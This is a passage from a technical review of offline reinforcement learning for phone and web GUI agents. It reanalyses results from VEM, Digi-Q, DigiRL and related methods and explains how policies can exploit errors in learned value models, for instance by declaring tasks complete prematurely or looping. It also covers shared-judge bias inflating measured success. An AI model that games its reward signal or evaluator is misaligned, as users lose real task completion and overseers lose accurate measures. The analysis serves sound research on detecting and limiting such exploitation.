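| DigiRL, logged data only | 21.0 | 38.98 | 14.0 | 14.29 |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 23.0 | 38.98 | 17.0 | 11.43 |
| VEM | 28.0 | 42.37 | 21.0 | 14.29 |

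VEM is first or tied for first in every column. The paper describes VEM's offline General score of 28.0% as a relative improvement of 21.7% over the strongest baseline, but that compares it with DigiRL with live practice, which scored 23.0%. SeeClick scored 26.0% on the same test, so the relative gain over the strongest baseline is 7.7%, or two percentage points.

The online leads are smaller than the percentages suggest. The paper doesn't state how many online tasks it used, but every General success rate is a multiple of 1/59 and every shopping rate is a multiple of 1/35. The average episode lengths on shopping tasks are also consistent with 35 tasks. If there were 59 General tasks and 35 shopping tasks, VEM completed 25 General tasks and both versions of DigiRL completed 23. On shopping tasks, VEM, CogAgent and the version of DigiRL without live practice each completed five, and the version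 with live practice completed four.

A 95% confidence interval for VEM's success rate is about 31% to 55% on the 59 General tasks and about 6% to 29% on the 35 shopping tasks, so a lead of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. The paper gives one figure per agent and doesn't report how results vary across repeated training runs.

The comparison with Auto-GUI is better evidence about the value model, because VEM's policy started from Auto-GUI. On the inferred counts, training raised the number of completed tasks from 17 to 25 on General and from 1 to 5 on shopping. Neither gain would be statistically significant on its own by conventional standards, and the two together are borderline. Training on the frozen score probably helped, though, because both gains are in the same direction and the offline results also rose, from 20 to 28% and from 18 to 21%.

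Whether VEM matched training on a live environment, as its paper claims, depends on how well the DigiRL baseline was working. Bai and colleagues reported that DigiRL with live practice succeeded on 71.9% of General tasks and 67.2% of shopping tasks, while the VEM paper reported 38.98% and 11.43% for the same baseline. The two evaluations used different judges at different times, and the VEM evaluation stopped shopping episodes after ten steps, whereas Bai and colleagues allowed twenty. Shopping episodes in VEM's training log average 11.1 steps, so many shopping tasks may not have been feasible in ten.

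A harder test can't fully explain DigiRL's much lower score in the VEM evaluation than in Bai and colleagues', because two other agents scored higher in the VEM evaluation on General tasks: Auto-GUI (28.81% against 14.6%) and CogAgent (38.98% against 25.0%). DigiRL's training may no longer have suited the websites by the time of the VEM evaluation, since Bai and colleagues had found that a frozen policy gets worse as sites change. Whatever the cause, the result is weak evidence that a learned score can replace live practice.

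The offline results avoid these problems, but they measure how often an agent's action matches the demonstrator's, and GPT-4o had labelled 214 of the 777 General test steps as bad. An agent that acted differently from the demonstrator on all 214 could match on at most 72.5% of steps, but VEM's policy matched on 82.6%. If both counts cover the same steps, the policy matched the demonstrator on at least 79 of the steps labelled bad. The training may not have discouraged these actions much, many of the labels may be wrong, or the matching rule may count two different taps as the same.

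*GUI-Libra* (2026) identifies a related weakness in training GUI agents by checking each action against a single demonstrated one. Because other actions may also be correct, the reward is ambiguous, and step-by-step offline measures predict online success poorly. This fits the VEM results, in which SeeClick ranked second of the seven agents offline on General tasks but second from last online. CogAgent had the lowest offline shopping score of any trained agent but tied for first online.

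The same finding also supports using value models, because a reward based on matching the demonstration counts every other action as wrong, while a value model can in principle give credit for a good action that nobody recorded.

The 2026 journal version of the paper, with Mengzhuo Chen as first author, extends the evaluation to Multimodal-Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that people carried out on websites. Its abstract describes the results across benchmarks as "state-of-the-art or highly competitive" and strengthens the comparison with live training from "matching" to "matches or exceeds". It gives no figures for either claim.

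### GPT-4o as labeller and judge

GPT-4o labelled the training steps and also judged the online episodes. If it makes the same mistake in both roles, the evaluation will count the mistake as progress.

One of the paper's example tasks is to search for top-rated burger restaurants on Google Maps. Suppose GPT-4o tends to accept ordinary web search results as good enough. It would then label declaring the task complete on a results page as good, the value model would learn this, and the policy would learn to stop there without opening Maps. The policy would be exploiting the value model, but GPT-4o would pass the episode in the online test. The value model's score and the measured success rate would both rise, even though the user still wouldn't have the search in Maps.

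*Preference Leakage* (2025) defines a similar problem for language models. One model generates training data, a student model trains on it, and a judge scores the student's outputs. Preference leakage occurs when the judge gives the student a higher score than an unrelated, equally good judge would, because the judge is related to the model that generated the data.

The link is less direct in VEM, because GPT-4o provided labels rather than outputs for the policy to copy, and it influenced the policy only through Qwen2-VL. A phone agent's taps also have no writing style for a judge to recognise. A shared misreading of certain screens or instructions could still carry over, but nobody has measured how large this effect is in VEM.

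Any such effect would probably favour VEM over the other trained agents, which learned from human demonstrations or, in DigiRL's case, from a Gemini judge. Two generous verdicts out of 59 would account for VEM's lead over DigiRL on General tasks, but its eight-task lead over Auto-GUI would take a larger bias. VEM also came first in the offline test, which used recorded human actions instead of a judge, by two tasks per hundred on General and three on shopping. GPT-4o's leniency is therefore unlikely to be the only reason VEM ranks first.

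A person could review each agent's online episodes, an inferred total of 94, in a few hours, or a model from another family could judge them. Bai and colleagues compared their Gemini judge with human ratings. The 90% agreement that Zheng and colleagues report applies to the step labels, so it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o is right about whole episodes from a policy trained on those labels.

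### What the performance bound assumes

Zheng and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best possible one:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ c(ε + ‖π̂ − β‖).

J is the true return, π\* the best policy, π̂ the trained policy and β the behaviour policy. ε is the value model's largest error on the log, measured against Q\*, the Q-function of π\*. The last term is the distance between the trained policy and the behaviour policy, and c is a constant that the paper does not specify.

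The proof has three steps. First, if the score is within ε of Q\* on logged actions, choosing the logged action with the highest score is nearly the same as choosing the one with the highest Q\*. Second, a coverage assumption ensures that the trained policy never chooses an action missing from the log. Third, if the policy stays close to β, it will mostly encounter screens like those in the log.

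Exploration violates the second step, because the policy samples its own actions on each screen and receives rewards for actions that are not in the log. Zheng and colleagues plot an example in which the policy's actions are conservative at first and spread over a much wider range during training. They present this as a good balance between exploring new actions and using known ones. The wider range also means that the value model has to score more and more actions for which the log has no labels, and the bound applies less and less.

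Restricting the policy to logged actions would remove much of the reason for training. GPT-4o labelled 3,126 of the 9,580 training steps as bad, about a third. On those screens, a policy can improve on the demonstrator only by taking an action that the log doesn't contain, unless the same screen appears in another episode with a better action. The bound doesn't guarantee these improvements, and its distance term grows as the policy makes them.

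The log must also contain the best policy's actions, or the bound can be false. Suppose the demonstrator took the same useless action on every screen, the value model scores this action perfectly, and the trained policy repeats it. Then ε and the distance from β are both zero. The bound therefore gives a loss of zero, even though the policy never completes a task and a better one could.

Neither c nor ε has been measured. The reported accuracy can't be used for ε because it measures how often the value model reproduces a binary label, and that label differs from Q\*. For example, a tap on an advertisement on the Newegg results page is labeled 0, but the best policy could then press BACK and still complete the task, so without discounting the true Q\* may be close to 1. In that case, a value model that reproduced every label would have an ε close to 1. No policy can lose more than 1 on a task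 with a single reward of 0 or 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing unless c is small.

### What a binary label leaves out

The labels are closer to a measure of whether an action is among the best available on a screen than to a probability of success. This may be enough for training, since a policy that always chose such an action wouldn't need an estimate of that probability. The 2026 version's abstract also fits this reading better, since it replaces "state-action values" with "value-aligned action utilities".

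The labels don't distinguish small mistakes from serious ones. Opening the wrong menu and buying the wrong product would both be labeled 0, although the user can undo only the first. When the best action is uncertain, the score therefore doesn't reward the policy for choosing an action that would do less harm if it were wrong.

They also make it hard to tell an action that was useful once from one that stays useful. In a hypothetical case, not one that Zheng and colleagues observed, a demonstrator opens the wrong app and presses HOME, and GPT-4o labels the press good, as its instructions suggest. The value model learns that HOME is a good action after a mistake. On the home screen, the list of earlier actions still includes the mistake, so the model scores a second press of HOME at 0.8, above the 0.7 it gives a tap on the right app.

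Training on these scores makes the policy press HOME again. The mistake doesn't show up during training, because the next screen comes from the log whatever the policy does. On a real phone, the second press leaves the home screen unchanged, and the policy may keep pressing HOME until it runs out of steps. GPT-4o would probably have labelled the second press bad, but it had no such press to label if no demonstrator ever pressed HOME twice. Rewarding progress from one screen to the next would give the second press zero, but this requires the next screen, which VEM was designed not to need.

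Widespread looping looks unlikely, based on a rough check of the average length of the online episodes. If loops had become common, episodes should have lengthened towards the ten-step limit. From Auto-GUI to VEM, the average hardly changed on General tasks, from 7.92 steps to 7.83, and fell on shopping tasks from 9.34 to 7.86.

Another possible cause of the drop on shopping tasks is that the policy stops too early. Across the 35 tasks, VEM's policy took about 52 fewer steps in total than Auto-GUI. Its five successful episodes can account for at most 45 of those, if each shrank from ten steps to one, and probably for closer to 20. So some of its failed episodes must also have ended sooner, most likely because the policy declared the task complete or impossible.

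This doesn't show that the value model overrates such declarations. CogAgent and DigiRL with live practice had even shorter shopping episodes, at 7.80 and 7.37 steps, and neither trained against VEM. An agent that gets lost less often may also reach a plausible but wrong page sooner. Settling this would require comparing the value model's score for the final declaration in failed episodes with what was on the screen. The paper plots a training loss but reports online results only for the finished agent, so it doesn't show how live success changed during training.

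### Freezing the model and limiting the policy

Zheng and colleagues argue that freezing the value model saves compute and makes training more stable. They fitted the value model in 12 hours on eight A100 GPUs, then trained the policy in under 8 hours on one, without running any emulators. They report steadier training than is typical of standard PPO.

They also argue that judging whether an action advances the user's goal is more robust than predicting the next screen. A change in a shop's layout may ruin a pixel-level prediction, while tapping the search box may still be an obvious first step. This argument is plausible and would help explain why training on old logs helped at all on current websites. Zheng and colleagues didn't test it separately, for example by measuring the value model's accuracy on redesigned pages.

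The training was also short. The policy made five passes over the data in batches of 32. If each pass used every logged screen once, that is about 520 updates on the General steps, 975 on the shopping steps, or 1,500 on both together. The learning rate was low, at 10⁻⁶. A policy may need more training than this to find and exploit the value model's errors, so the good online results are weak evidence about what would happen with ten times as much training.

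Zheng and colleagues attribute the stability partly to "gradient-constrained policy updates". Such constraints limit how far the policy moves in one update, but many small moves in the same direction can still add up. A penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point limits the total movement. *GUI-Libra* says the importance of this penalty is overlooked when only some of the correct actions can be verified by the reward. VEM has a similar problem because only logged actions have labels.

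The effect of the penalty can be worked out exactly for a single screen. If training maximises the expected score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

Suppose that Auto-GUI declares a task complete on a given screen 1% of the time, and that the value model wrongly scores that action 0.9 and scores every other action 0.5. With a penalty strength of λ = 0.5, the trained policy declares completion about 2% of the time. As the penalty weakens, this rises to 36% at λ = 0.1 and 97% at λ = 0.05.

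The penalty also limits good actions that Auto-GUI seldom took. If the 0.9 is correct and belongs to the tap that would complete the task, the policy still makes that tap only 2% of the time at λ = 0.5. Because the penalty applies equally to correct and mistaken values, the right strength depends on how reliable the value model is on actions outside the log, which VEM's held-out test doesn't measure.

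## Training experiments with a Q-function learned from logged episodes

VEM learned its scores from GPT-4o's ratings of single steps. A value model can also learn from what happened later in each logged episode, so that its score estimates the chance of eventual success. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used such a model to train a phone agent, which completed far more tasks than the agent that produced the log. The paper also used one Q-function to train policies by three methods, and success on shopping tasks ranged from 19% to 58%. The policy that moved furthest from the data did much worse than the best one. This could be a sign that it exploited the Q-function, but unstable training could also explain it.

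### DigiRL and its state-only value functions

Four of Digi-Q's five authors had worked on its predecessor, DigiRL. DigiRL's main value function, V(s), takes a screen and an instruction and estimates the probability that the episode will succeed. Bai and colleagues fitted it to the final outcomes of past episodes. To judge an action, DigiRL compares the values of the screens before and after it, and mixes in the outcome of the episode:

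A = λᵏr + (1 − λᵏr)(V(s′) − V(s)).

A, the advantage, measures how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour on that screen. The outcome r is 1 or 0, k is the number of steps left in the episode, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 0.4 on the Newegg results page and 0.6 on the product page. The tap that opened the product page has an advantage of 0.2 if the episode later failed, or 0.4 if it succeeded two steps later and λ = 0.5. DigiRL keeps the actions whose advantage exceeds 1 divided by the step limit, which is 0.05 for shopping tasks, and trains the policy to imitate them.

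DigiRL only imitates actions that an agent actually took, so its policy can't exploit overestimated values for unlogged actions, but it also can't learn that a different tap on a logged screen would have been better. That would require a Q-function, which can compare several actions on one screen without trying them.

### How Digi-Q learns its scores

Auto-GUI generated the log on Android emulators, with 1,296 shopping episodes and 1,008 General episodes. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled each episode a success or a failure.

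Digi-Q first trains a vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, to predict whether an action will change the screen. The labels are computed directly from the log. A label is "yes" if the next screenshot's pixels differ from the current one's by more than a threshold, and "no" otherwise. The model's input is only the current screenshot, with a cursor drawn on it if the action is a tap, and a text description of the action. Bai and colleagues included this stage because the original model often failed to predict even whether a click would open a new page.

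They then froze the vision-language model and trained a small network on top of its internal features to output Q(s, a). This network has about 1% as many parameters as the full model. It learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which minimises

E[(Q(s, a) − r − γV̄(s′))²].

The target for an action's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next screen. That value is itself an estimate, so the method is learning partly from its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which stops the target from shifting at every step. A second loss fits the value of a screen to the average score of the actions a policy would take there:

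E[(V(s) − Q̄(s, a′))²], with a′ from the policy.

Suppose one logged episode opens an advertisement, goes back, searches Newegg and selects the right product. Another searches at once but taps the wrong product and fails. Labelling each action with the final outcome (the Monte Carlo method) would give the second episode's search a 0. TD learning instead gives the search the value of the results page, which may be high because other episodes succeeded from there. A policy can then combine the quick search from the failed episode with the correct tap from the successful one. Bai and colleagues show a case where Digi-Q's agent combined a long success and a short failure in this way.

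Bootstrapping also spreads mistakes. If V overrates the results page, every action that leads there gets a target that is too high, and so do the actions before it. Monte Carlo labels avoid this problem because they come only from the judge's decision.

The published algorithm finishes training the value functions before it starts to change the policy. The actions a′ therefore come from the starting agent, Auto-GUI, and Q estimates the chance of success if Auto-GUI takes over after the action. Because the target averages over actions instead of using ordinary Q-learning's maximum, it avoids one source of overestimation. However, Q may underrate actions that lead to pages Auto-GUI handles badly but a better policy could handle well.

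The last stage, policy extraction, uses the scores to train the policy. For each logged screen, Bai and colleagues stored 64 actions sampled from Auto-GUI. During training, they take 16 candidates and train the policy to imitate the highest-scoring one if its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is high enough. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes Digi-Q as using conservative variants of Q-learning and ranking candidates when the agent is deployed, but the Digi-Q paper describes ordinary TD learning and ranking during training.

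### Results on live phones

Bai and colleagues tested each agent on 96 tasks from each part of the dataset. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed, with the standard deviation across repeated training runs. Filtered behaviour cloning, the simplest baseline trained on outcomes, imitates successful episodes.

| Agent | General | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GUI, before training | 22.9 | 25.0 |
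| Filtered behaviour cloning, logged data only | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 43.8 ± 1.7 |
| DigiRL, logged data only | 59.0 ± 4.7 | 47.6 ± 4.2 |
| Digi-Q, logged data only | 71.2 ± 2.1 | 58.0 ± 2.1 |
| DigiRL, with live practice | 74.5 ± 2.6 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

Digi-Q led DigiRL trained on logged data by about 12 tasks in 96 on General and 10 on shopping. This is much stronger evidence than VEM's lead of one or two tasks. DigiRL with live practice scored 3.3 percentage points higher than Digi-Q on General and 0.7 points lower on shopping. The General gap is slightly more than the standard deviation of either agent's runs. So on these tasks, a Q-function learned from a log did nearly as well as further practice on emulators. Digi-Q also outperformed offline DigiRL at every log size tested, down to 256 episodes.

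Gemini judged both the training and test episodes, so a policy could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes. Gemini's judgements agreed closely with human ratings in 2024, but those were judgements of earlier agents. This possible bias is less of a concern when comparing the policy with filtered behaviour cloning and DigiRL, which also learned from Gemini's judgements.

These numbers aren't comparable to the DigiRL results in Zheng and colleagues' VEM paper. That paper's live test used a different judge and a shorter limit on shopping episodes, and its offline test measured agreement with recorded human actions.

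Even the two papers from nearly the same team report different scores for DigiRL. With live practice, it completed 67.2% of shopping tasks in the 2024 paper and 57.3% in the 2025 one. Bai and colleagues say the shopping scores were lower mainly because, by then, Newegg often blocked the agent and Costco's site didn't accept the ENTER key. We therefore can't reliably tell from the published results whether Digi-Q or VEM produces the better agent.

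### One Q-function, three ways to train the policy

The most informative experiment for exploitation holds the Q-function fixed and changes only how the policy learns from it.

REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the action's advantage, A. This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates every logged action with a weight of exp(A/β), which is always positive, so it never directly lowers an action's probability. The temperature β controls how strongly the weights favour actions with a higher advantage. Digi-Q's own method imitates the best of 16 candidate actions.

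| Method | Actions used per screen | Training epochs | Shopping success | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GUI, before training | – | – | 25.0% | 0 |
| REINFORCE | 1, from the log | 120 | 37.5 ± 4.7% | 7.15 |
| AWR | 1, from the log | 30 | 19.4 ± 1.3% | 2.84 |
| Best of 16 | 16, sampled from Auto-GUI | 30 | 58.0 ± 2.1% | 3.28 |

REINFORCE moved the policy more than twice as far from the data as best-of-16 did, and its success rate was 20 percentage points lower. One would expect this if the policy had reached actions that the Q-function overrates. But AWR stayed closest to the data and had the lowest success rate, so distance alone doesn't explain the results. KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, and a large change can be an improvement.

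There is a further difficulty with blaming exploitation. According to the paper's appendix, REINFORCE used only the logged action on each screen. The Q-function then never scored the policy's own proposals, so it couldn't have rewarded an overrated action that was missing from the log. It might still have overrated some logged actions, and the policy could have learned to repeat those. (The general formula for REINFORCE elsewhere in the paper samples actions from the policy. If the experiment did the same, exploitation of unlogged actions is possible after all.)

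Bai and colleagues instead suspect the negative gradients. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the log contains the first action with a negative advantage. Lowering that action's probability raises the other two. In a standard softmax policy, the update raises the 0.3 action more than the 0.1 action, even if the less likely one is much better, because neither has been scored.

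In live training, the pressure to make a bad action less likely fades as the policy stops choosing it. But in a fixed log, the bad action comes up on every pass, and the objective keeps improving as the action's log-probability falls towards minus infinity. A policy can therefore move far from the data without exploiting errors in the Q-function.

In one of the paper's examples, the REINFORCE agent clicked the warehouse button on Costco's site ten times before trying anything else. The Q-function may have overrated that click, or negative gradients may have left the policy with few other likely actions. Comparing the average Q-scores of the REINFORCE and best-of-16 policies' actions would help to settle which. If REINFORCE scored higher while completing fewer tasks, that would be strong evidence of exploitation, while a lower score would suggest instability. Bai and colleagues report success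 and KL divergence but not this comparison.

They say AWR did poorly because it is too conservative. But a policy that hardly changed should have stayed near 25%, and AWR fell to 19.4%. That drop is about five tasks in 96, so it may be chance. It is harder to explain why AWR did so much worse than filtered behaviour cloning, which reached 43.8% without using a Q-function.

The temperature, β, may explain AWR's 19.4% result. The appendix describes the advantages as very small. If they were around ±0.05 and β was 1, the weights would range only from about 0.95 to 1.05, and AWR would imitate failed episodes almost as much as successful ones. DigiRL (Bai et al.) reports that AWR's exponential weights came close to simple filtering only after extensive temperature tuning. The 19.4% is therefore weak evidence against staying close to the data.

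In this comparison, best-of-16 worked well with this Q-function, but the reason is unclear because the methods differ in the number of actions per screen, the use of negative gradients and the length of training.

### What happens with more candidates

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of candidates, N, which is a cleaner test because the rest of the method stays the same. Success rose with each increase in N, from 1 to 4, 8 and 16. With N = 1, the policy imitates a single sampled action if that action's advantage is high enough. Larger values of N give the Q-function more influence but also select more strongly for its errors, as shown earlier for choosing the highest of N noisy scores. Up to N = 16, the benefit of finding better actions outweighed the harm from these errors.

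They report no results for more than 16 actions per screen, although they had stored 64. With more actions, success might have kept rising, levelled off or started to fall. A fall would have been the clearest sign that the search had begun to select actions that the Q-function overrated.

The sampling method limits how much harm an error in the Q-function can do. Suppose the Q-function always gives its top score to one bad action, which Auto-GUI takes with probability p. The policy learns to imitate that action only when it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table shows how often the policy would take the bad action if it matched its training targets exactly.

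| Auto-GUI takes the bad action | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% of the time | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% of the time | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

Best-of-16 can make an action at most 16 times as likely, which keeps the policy away from most of the strange actions where a Q-function is least reliable. It does little to prevent a bad action that Auto-GUI already takes fairly often. The same limit applies to good actions, so the method can't teach the agent actions it would almost never have tried. Policy-gradient training on the policy's own samples, as with VEM, has no such limit unless the developers add one.

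### Q-functions that ignore the action

VEM's scores might have depended mostly on the screen and hardly at all on the proposed action, and the same can happen to a Q-function. Q(s, a) is then approximately V(s), and the small differences between the 16 candidates' scores may be mostly noise. If so, the policy imitates whichever candidate scored highest by chance.

Bai and colleagues observed this when they changed the features given to the Q-function. The trained policy completed 31.9% of shopping tasks with LLaVA-1.5's original features, only seven percentage points more than Auto-GUI. It completed 47.6% with features from two smaller models, BLIP-2 for images and BERT for text, and 58.0% with features from LLaVA-1.5 after the screen-change training. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two weaker versions of the Q-function was less sensitive to the action, but in its examples neither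 could reliably distinguish taps at different positions.

The screen-change training may introduce a bias toward actions that change many pixels. Opening an advertisement changes most of the screen, while ticking a box that the task requires changes very little. The final Q-function learns from success and failure, so it can correct for this bias where the log has enough examples, but it might still overrate large visual changes on actions with little data. Bai and colleagues didn't test for this.

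The Q-functions were compared with human judgement on 483 hand-labelled states, so this test, unlike VEM's accuracy test, doesn't depend on labels from another model. Training the whole vision-language model by TD learning gave lower accuracy than freezing it for the same amount of computation, and beyond some point more training reduced accuracy. Freezing the model avoided this decline.

### Learning from final outcomes instead

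When Bai and colleagues replaced TD learning with Monte Carlo labels, success on shopping tasks fell from 58.0% to 37.5%, which they attribute to noise. A correct search gets a label of 0 if the agent makes a mistake five steps later, and a pointless detour gets a 1 if the agent recovers. These errors average out over many similar episodes, but a log of about 1,300 episodes may not contain enough similar ones.

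Wang, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Autonomous GUI Navigation via Agentic-Q Estimation and Step-Wise Policy Optimization*, had more success with outcome labels. They ran a web agent eight times on each task and discarded tasks that it always or never completed. They labelled every step with the outcome of its episode and trained a Q-model to predict the label. To train the policy, they had the agent propose several actions on each logged page and used the Q-model's scores as rewards. They included negative gradients in the updates but limited the size of each change.

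On live websites, the agent's success rate on WebVoyager rose from 68.7% to 77.8–78.8%, depending on the training algorithm. On Online-Mind2Web, which covers a wider range of sites than the training data, it rose from 52.7% to 62.7–64.0%. This kind of training can therefore work even with Monte Carlo labels or negative gradients.

Several differences could explain why the labels worked better here. The repeated attempts give a better estimate of each step's chance of success. The policy's own proposals get scores, so lowering one action's probability doesn't shift probability to unscored actions. The loss function may also matter, since Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which treats success as a yes-or-no prediction, while Digi-Q's Monte Carlo version used regression. In the DigiRL experiments, switching from regression to cross-entropy improved performance by about 12%.

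Wang and colleagues' basic algorithm divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Two actions scored 0.700 and 0.702 therefore have the same influence as two scored 0.2 and 0.9, even though the smaller difference is probably noise. Discarding pages where the scores were nearly equal, or where all the proposed actions were identical, raised success on WebVoyager from 73.4% to 76.5%.

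They also varied how many recent steps the Q-model received, from one to ten. With longer histories, the policy's entropy (the variety in its actions) fell quickly, and so did its success rate. They attribute this to the Q-model giving less weight to the current page, and used a history of one step. Exploitation could also explain the result, because a policy exploiting a less reliable Q-model would concentrate on a few overrated actions. But policies can lose variety too early even when the reward is correct, and the experiment doesn't compare the Q-model's scores with live success during training.

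Outcome labels are also ambiguous when the task is ambiguous. In one example, the agent had to find the price of an iPhone 14 Plus on Apple's website, which no longer listed it. After 34 steps the agent switched to Google, and it found a price by step 39. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of flexible planning. A user who wanted Apple's own price might call it a failure, and a Q-model trained on labels that count such answers as successes would learn to assign high values to the actions that lead to them.

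### Conservative Q-learning and related methods

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have developed several ways to stop a policy from choosing actions that are missing from the logs and that the Q-function overrates. These methods adjust the Q-function's scores, limit which actions are used to compute them, or constrain the policy.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the scores. It adds a penalty to the TD loss, which for each logged screen and action is

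α[log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the sum is over all possible actions a′. The first term pushes down every action's score, and pushes hardest on the highest ones. The second pushes the logged action's score back up. For an action that appears often in the log, the two roughly cancel, while a rare action with a high score is pushed down.

In the earlier Newegg example, the value model scored the correct tap at 0.70 and a premature declaration of success at 0.75, and only one in a thousand logged actions on that page was a declaration. Suppose these are the only two actions, the network can set each score separately, and the fitting loss is half the squared error. With α = 1, the penalty lowers the declaration's score to about −4.4 and leaves the tap's at about 0.71, so the policy then prefers the tap.

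CQL lowers the score of a rare action whether the action is overrated or good. Even if the declaration were correct and deserved 0.95, its score would fall to about −4.4. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practitioners often keep scores from becoming too low to be useful by setting α between 1 and 10, or by adjusting it automatically based on the gap between the scores of logged and unlogged actions.

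The penalty is also harder to compute for computer use than for small problems. *SeqRoute* (2026) applies CQL to a system that chooses between a cheap and an expensive language model on a limited budget. The log has few calls to the expensive model when the budget is low, and overrating such a call could use up the remaining money. With only two choices, the penalty's sum over actions has two terms. A phone agent can tap anywhere and type any text, so training has to estimate the sum from sampled actions, and an overrated action that is never sampled may go unpenalized. *QLASS* (2025) gives the unlimited number of possible text outputs as one reason not to apply standard deep Q-learning directly to language agents.

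Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking for the scores of unlogged actions while it trains the Q-function. In place of the maximum over all actions, it estimates a value near the top of the range of logged ones. It does this with an asymmetric squared loss,

|τ − 1(d < 0)| d², with d = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where 1(d < 0) is 1 if d is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5 this gives the ordinary average. With τ = 0.9, V is penalised nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high. If half the logged actions on a kind of screen have a Q-value of 0.2 and half have 0.8, V is 0.5 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. Digi-Q's average over actions sampled from Auto-GUI is more cautious about the size of V, but some of the actions it samples may not be in the log.

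Implicit Q-learning usually trains the policy by advantage-weighted regression, so the policy also learns only from logged actions. This protects it from learning unlogged actions that the Q-function overrates, but limits it to actions that someone tried on a similar screen. Phone screens rarely recur exactly, so the method depends on how well the network identifies similar screens.

Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, used IQL's loss and AWR to train language agents for two text-based environments. Their agent splits each task into subtasks and keeps a running summary of its progress. Starting from the Mistral-7B model, it scored 75.2 on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and 97.0 in ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. The best results from earlier methods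 were 65.1 and 76.9. They report that the agent outperformed existing methods after imitation alone, before any reinforcement learning, so these leads don't measure how much IQL contributed.

A KL constraint limits how far the policy can shift toward high-scoring actions, without changing the scores themselves. AWR is closely related because its target policy is proportional to the behaviour policy times exp(A/β). The solution to the KL-penalised problem described for VEM has the same form, with β as the penalty strength. Best-of-N is also an implicit constraint, since no action can become more than N times as likely as in the policy that supplied the candidates. Digi-Q is therefore a partial test of constrained optimisation. Bai and colleagues did not test the other methods, which would require training Digi-Q's Q-function with CQL's penalty or IQL's loss and comparing live success as N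 increases.

All of these methods assume that the rewards in the log are correct. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines IQL with rewards from a vision-language model. IQL can keep the policy from relying on unlogged actions, but if the reward model consistently gives high rewards to a bad action in the log, IQL will learn to assign that action a high value. Systematic mistakes by Digi-Q's Gemini judge would cause the same problem.

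### Using the Q-function after the policy changes

Bai and colleagues warn that their Q-function may become unreliable if developers use it to keep improving a policy online. As the policy improves, it drifts from the one that produced the log, so the Q-function scores actions and screens that it has less data on. The Q-function also still estimates what would happen if Auto-GUI finished the task, which becomes less and less relevant.

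Repeating the extraction step would also remove the protection that comes from sampling candidates from Auto-GUI. If Auto-GUI chooses a bad action 1% of the time and the Q-function always ranks it first, the policy takes that action about 15% of the time after one round of best-of-16. If the new policy then supplies the candidates for a second round with the same Q-function, the figure rises to about 92%.

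Retraining the Q-function between rounds could prevent this. After the first round, the agent would take the bad action often enough on real devices for the resulting failures to appear in the data, and TD learning would lower the action's score. Bai and colleagues suggest starting from QT-Opt, a 2018 system for robotic manipulation that learned a Q-function by TD learning during real-world interaction. On a phone, this would need new live episodes in every round and a judge that recognises the failures.

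## Training experiments inside predicted screens

VEM and Digi-Q score actions on logged screens, but other researchers train agents on screens predicted by a world model. In the most informative experiment so far, web agents that practised only on predicted pages tended to do worse than an imitation-trained baseline. Mixing short predicted rollouts with real expert episodes, however, nearly doubled an agent's success rate on WebArena.

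### Three ways to predict a screen

The simplest method is to predict the next page as text. Web world models often use the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's links, buttons, fields and text that browsers build for screen readers. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on about a million recorded episodes. The recordings came from crawlers that acted at random, agents that explored sites freely, agents that carried out set tasks, and existing datasets. Training minimises

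L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log P_θ(sₜ₊₁ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)],

where I is the instruction, s is a page and a is an action. This makes the page that actually came next more likely, given everything before it.

The objective covers only recorded actions, so a world model has the same coverage problem as a value model. Cleaning the recordings can reduce coverage further. Xiao and colleagues removed steps in which the action didn't visibly change the page, because of slow networks or loading failures, and for the set tasks they kept only successful episodes. This filtering removes bad data but leaves fewer examples of buttons that do nothing and attempts that fail. It may be one reason that WebWorld, as they report, tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action.

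A second method predicts text first and then draws the screen. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, applies this method to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. One model takes the screenshot and the action as input and describes the change, for example that column H becomes highlighted. An image-editing model then redraws the screenshot to match. Most of an office window stays the same after a click, so the first model can describe only the part that changes.

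One test compared the action an agent chose after seeing the real screenshot with the one it chose after reading the predicted description, to check whether the description kept the information the agent needed. The two matched 56% of the time for GPT-4.1-mini and 47% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 50% and 39% before training. Some of the mismatch probably comes from replacing an image with text.

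Guan and colleagues let agents preview candidate actions as predicted screens before choosing one, but didn't train an agent on those screens. The previews raised GPT-4o's task score from 45.6% to 47.2%. Adding the text description to the predicted image lowered the scores of all four agents tested, and two of them did worse than with no world model.

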